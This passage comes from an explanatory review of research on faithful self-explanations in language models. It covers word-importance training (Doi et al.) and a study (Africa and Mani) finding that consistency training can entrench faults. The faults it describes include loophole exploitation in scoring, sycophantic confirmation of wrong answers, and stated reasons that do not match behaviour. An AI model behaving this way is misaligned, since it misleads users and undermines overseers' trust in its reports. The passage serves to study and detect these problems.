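Even a perfect correlation wouldn't rule out a contradiction. "A dirt bike is a motorbike" and "A dirt bike is not a motorbike" depend on the same input words, so both could match the ranking for the same answer.

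Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, use a simpler kind of explanation, in which the model names the one word that mattered most. To build the training data, they black out each word in turn and record how far the probability of the model's answer falls. If $P$ is the probability of that answer for the full text and $P_w$ is its probability with the word $w$ blacked out, the influence of $w$ is

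$$I_w = P - P_w$$

In "I hate waking up early", the most influential word might be "hate". The researchers trained Tulu 2, an older model based on Llama 2, on 50,000 such examples in one of three styles: naming the word, copying the text with the word blacked out, or changing the word so that the answer would flip, as in "I love waking up early".

An explanation passes the test if making the edit it suggests changes the model's answer. For the 13-billion-parameter model judging the sentiment of social media posts, the pass rate for named words rose from 14% to 26%. Training on the correct sentiment labels, the baseline, left it at 14%. A pass rate of 26% is still low, but the ceiling is low too, because many answers stay the same whichever single word is removed. Even the words in the training data, which were chosen by measurement, passed only 30% of the time.

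Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks and styles. After learning to name words in social media posts, the model got better at naming them in SNLI (by 7 points) and in news headlines (by 4). It also improved at making edits that flip its answer, which it hadn't practised. The two editing styles carried over poorly to new tasks, and in a few cases training made explanations worse even on the task the model was trained on.

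Doi and colleagues take the spread across styles as a sign of a general ability. They note that the model named words such as "not" and "hate" in posts but "Iraq" and "Google" in headlines, so it wasn't repeating a fixed list. But an outsider would choose those words too, so the model may have learned which words usually determine any classifier's answer. Training a second copy on the words that influenced a *different* model would help distinguish the two explanations. If that copy did equally well, the training would have taught it about the task and little about itself.

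### Making a fault more consistent

Training can also make a model more consistent in doing something wrong. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven methods that train a model to give consistent outputs. Some methods sample several replies and train on the one that scores best, some have the model revise its own draft, and some train it to respond to a prompt containing a biasing cue as it would without the cue. None trains explanations to match behaviour, so the study doesn't test the methods above, but it is a warning about the general approach.

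Researchers gave open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters one of four faults, then applied the methods and measured whether the fault had become less common.

| Fault | Runs in which it became less common |
|---|---|
| Broad misbehaviour after training on narrow bad advice | 72% |
| Exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored | 63% |
| Relying on accidental patterns in the data | 50% |
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 25% |

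The researchers created the last fault, sycophancy, by training models on conversations in which users correctly stated the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. The models then confirmed wrong answers too, such as that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 (it is 6).

The two methods that use biasing cues had the largest effects. They reduced loophole exploitation by about 50 percentage points but increased sycophancy by 10 and 19 points. Earlier work had found that these methods reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how the models behaved before training. An ordinary model usually gives a sound reply when there is no cue, so training it to give the same reply when there is one removes the bias. Their models were sycophantic even without a cue, so the same training spread the sycophancy.

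For methods that select replies, they prove that choosing the highest-scoring of several makes a fault more common if high-scoring replies are more likely to have it. Suppose half of a model's replies score high, and the fault appears in 60% of those and 40% of the rest (invented figures). A random reply has the fault half the time. The best of three is a high-scoring one unless all three score low, so it has the fault with probability

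$$(1 - 0.5^3)\times 0.6 + 0.5^3 \times 0.4 = 0.575$$

In most cases, the scores were almost unrelated to the faults, so selection can't account for most of the changes. As a control, the researchers trained models on a single reply per prompt, without scoring or revision. This also reduced the exploitation of loopholes, by 7 points, but left sycophancy almost unchanged. Having models revise their drafts raised sycophancy by about 8 points. Some of the apparent benefit of consistency training therefore comes from training a model on its own text.

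The faults were artificial, and language models did much of the grading. Sycophancy also rose mainly in Llama models without chat training (by about 20 points on average) and hardly rose in the versions with it. Pres and colleagues, who argue for consistency training, acknowledge the finding about sycophancy. Their general proposal combines the consistency score with an ordinary training objective, which could penalise a consistent mistake if that objective detects it. Africa and Mani recommend removing faults such as sycophancy before consistency training and retesting the model afterwards.

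Training behaviour to match explanations carries the same danger. If a model's stated rule is bad, this training will make it follow that rule more reliably. Training only the explanations avoids this but does not correct the behaviour. In the donut example, the model's explanations began to acknowledge its sycophancy, but its answers remained sycophantic.

### Evidence that the reason affects the answer

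A higher score may partly reflect how a particular judge interprets an explanation. After behaviour training in *Self-CTRL*, the Llama judges rated replies as much more consistent with the rules, yet the model refused only 62% of the requests that Gemini predicted it would refuse. The researchers suggest that the rules were still so vague that Llama and Gemini interpreted them differently. Having people, or a judge not used in training, score the trained explanations would reveal such a gap.

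Researchers could test whether training has taught a model about itself or about the subject by repeating the comparison by Mayne and colleagues, in which explanations from another model produced about nine tenths of the gain in prediction. If training makes a model's reasons more faithful, the advantage of its own explanations over another model's should grow. None of the training studies includes this comparison in its main results.

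It is easier to check whether the answers have shifted to fit the explanations. Hase and Potts included the model's existing answers to the related questions in its training data to keep those answers from changing, and the simulator given only answers would have revealed a large shift. Explanation-consistency finetuning had no such control, so its gains are the hardest to interpret.

A model could pass all these checks and still give the same answer when its stated reason no longer applies. The cue experiments come closest to testing this. Removing the user's opinion usually changes the trained model's answer if the model gave deference to the user as a reason, and usually leaves it unchanged if not. This is good evidence that training made the model's claims about its decisions more accurate for planted cues that favour an option. Doi and colleagues have similar evidence for single words,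 but it is weaker because they built the training data with the same procedure as the test. None of these studies reports a comparable result for general reasons such as "all birds can fly".

A written reason can also be accurate without helping to produce the answer. Hase and Potts cite other training methods that aim to give written reasoning more influence over the answer, but their own tests don't measure that influence. Researchers could measure it in the donut example by deleting the sentence in which the model defers to the user, then letting the model finish its reply. If the model now said that eating the donut was wrong, the deleted sentence would have helped produce the original answer. If the model still sided with the user, the sentence would have accurately described a decision that the model would make without it.
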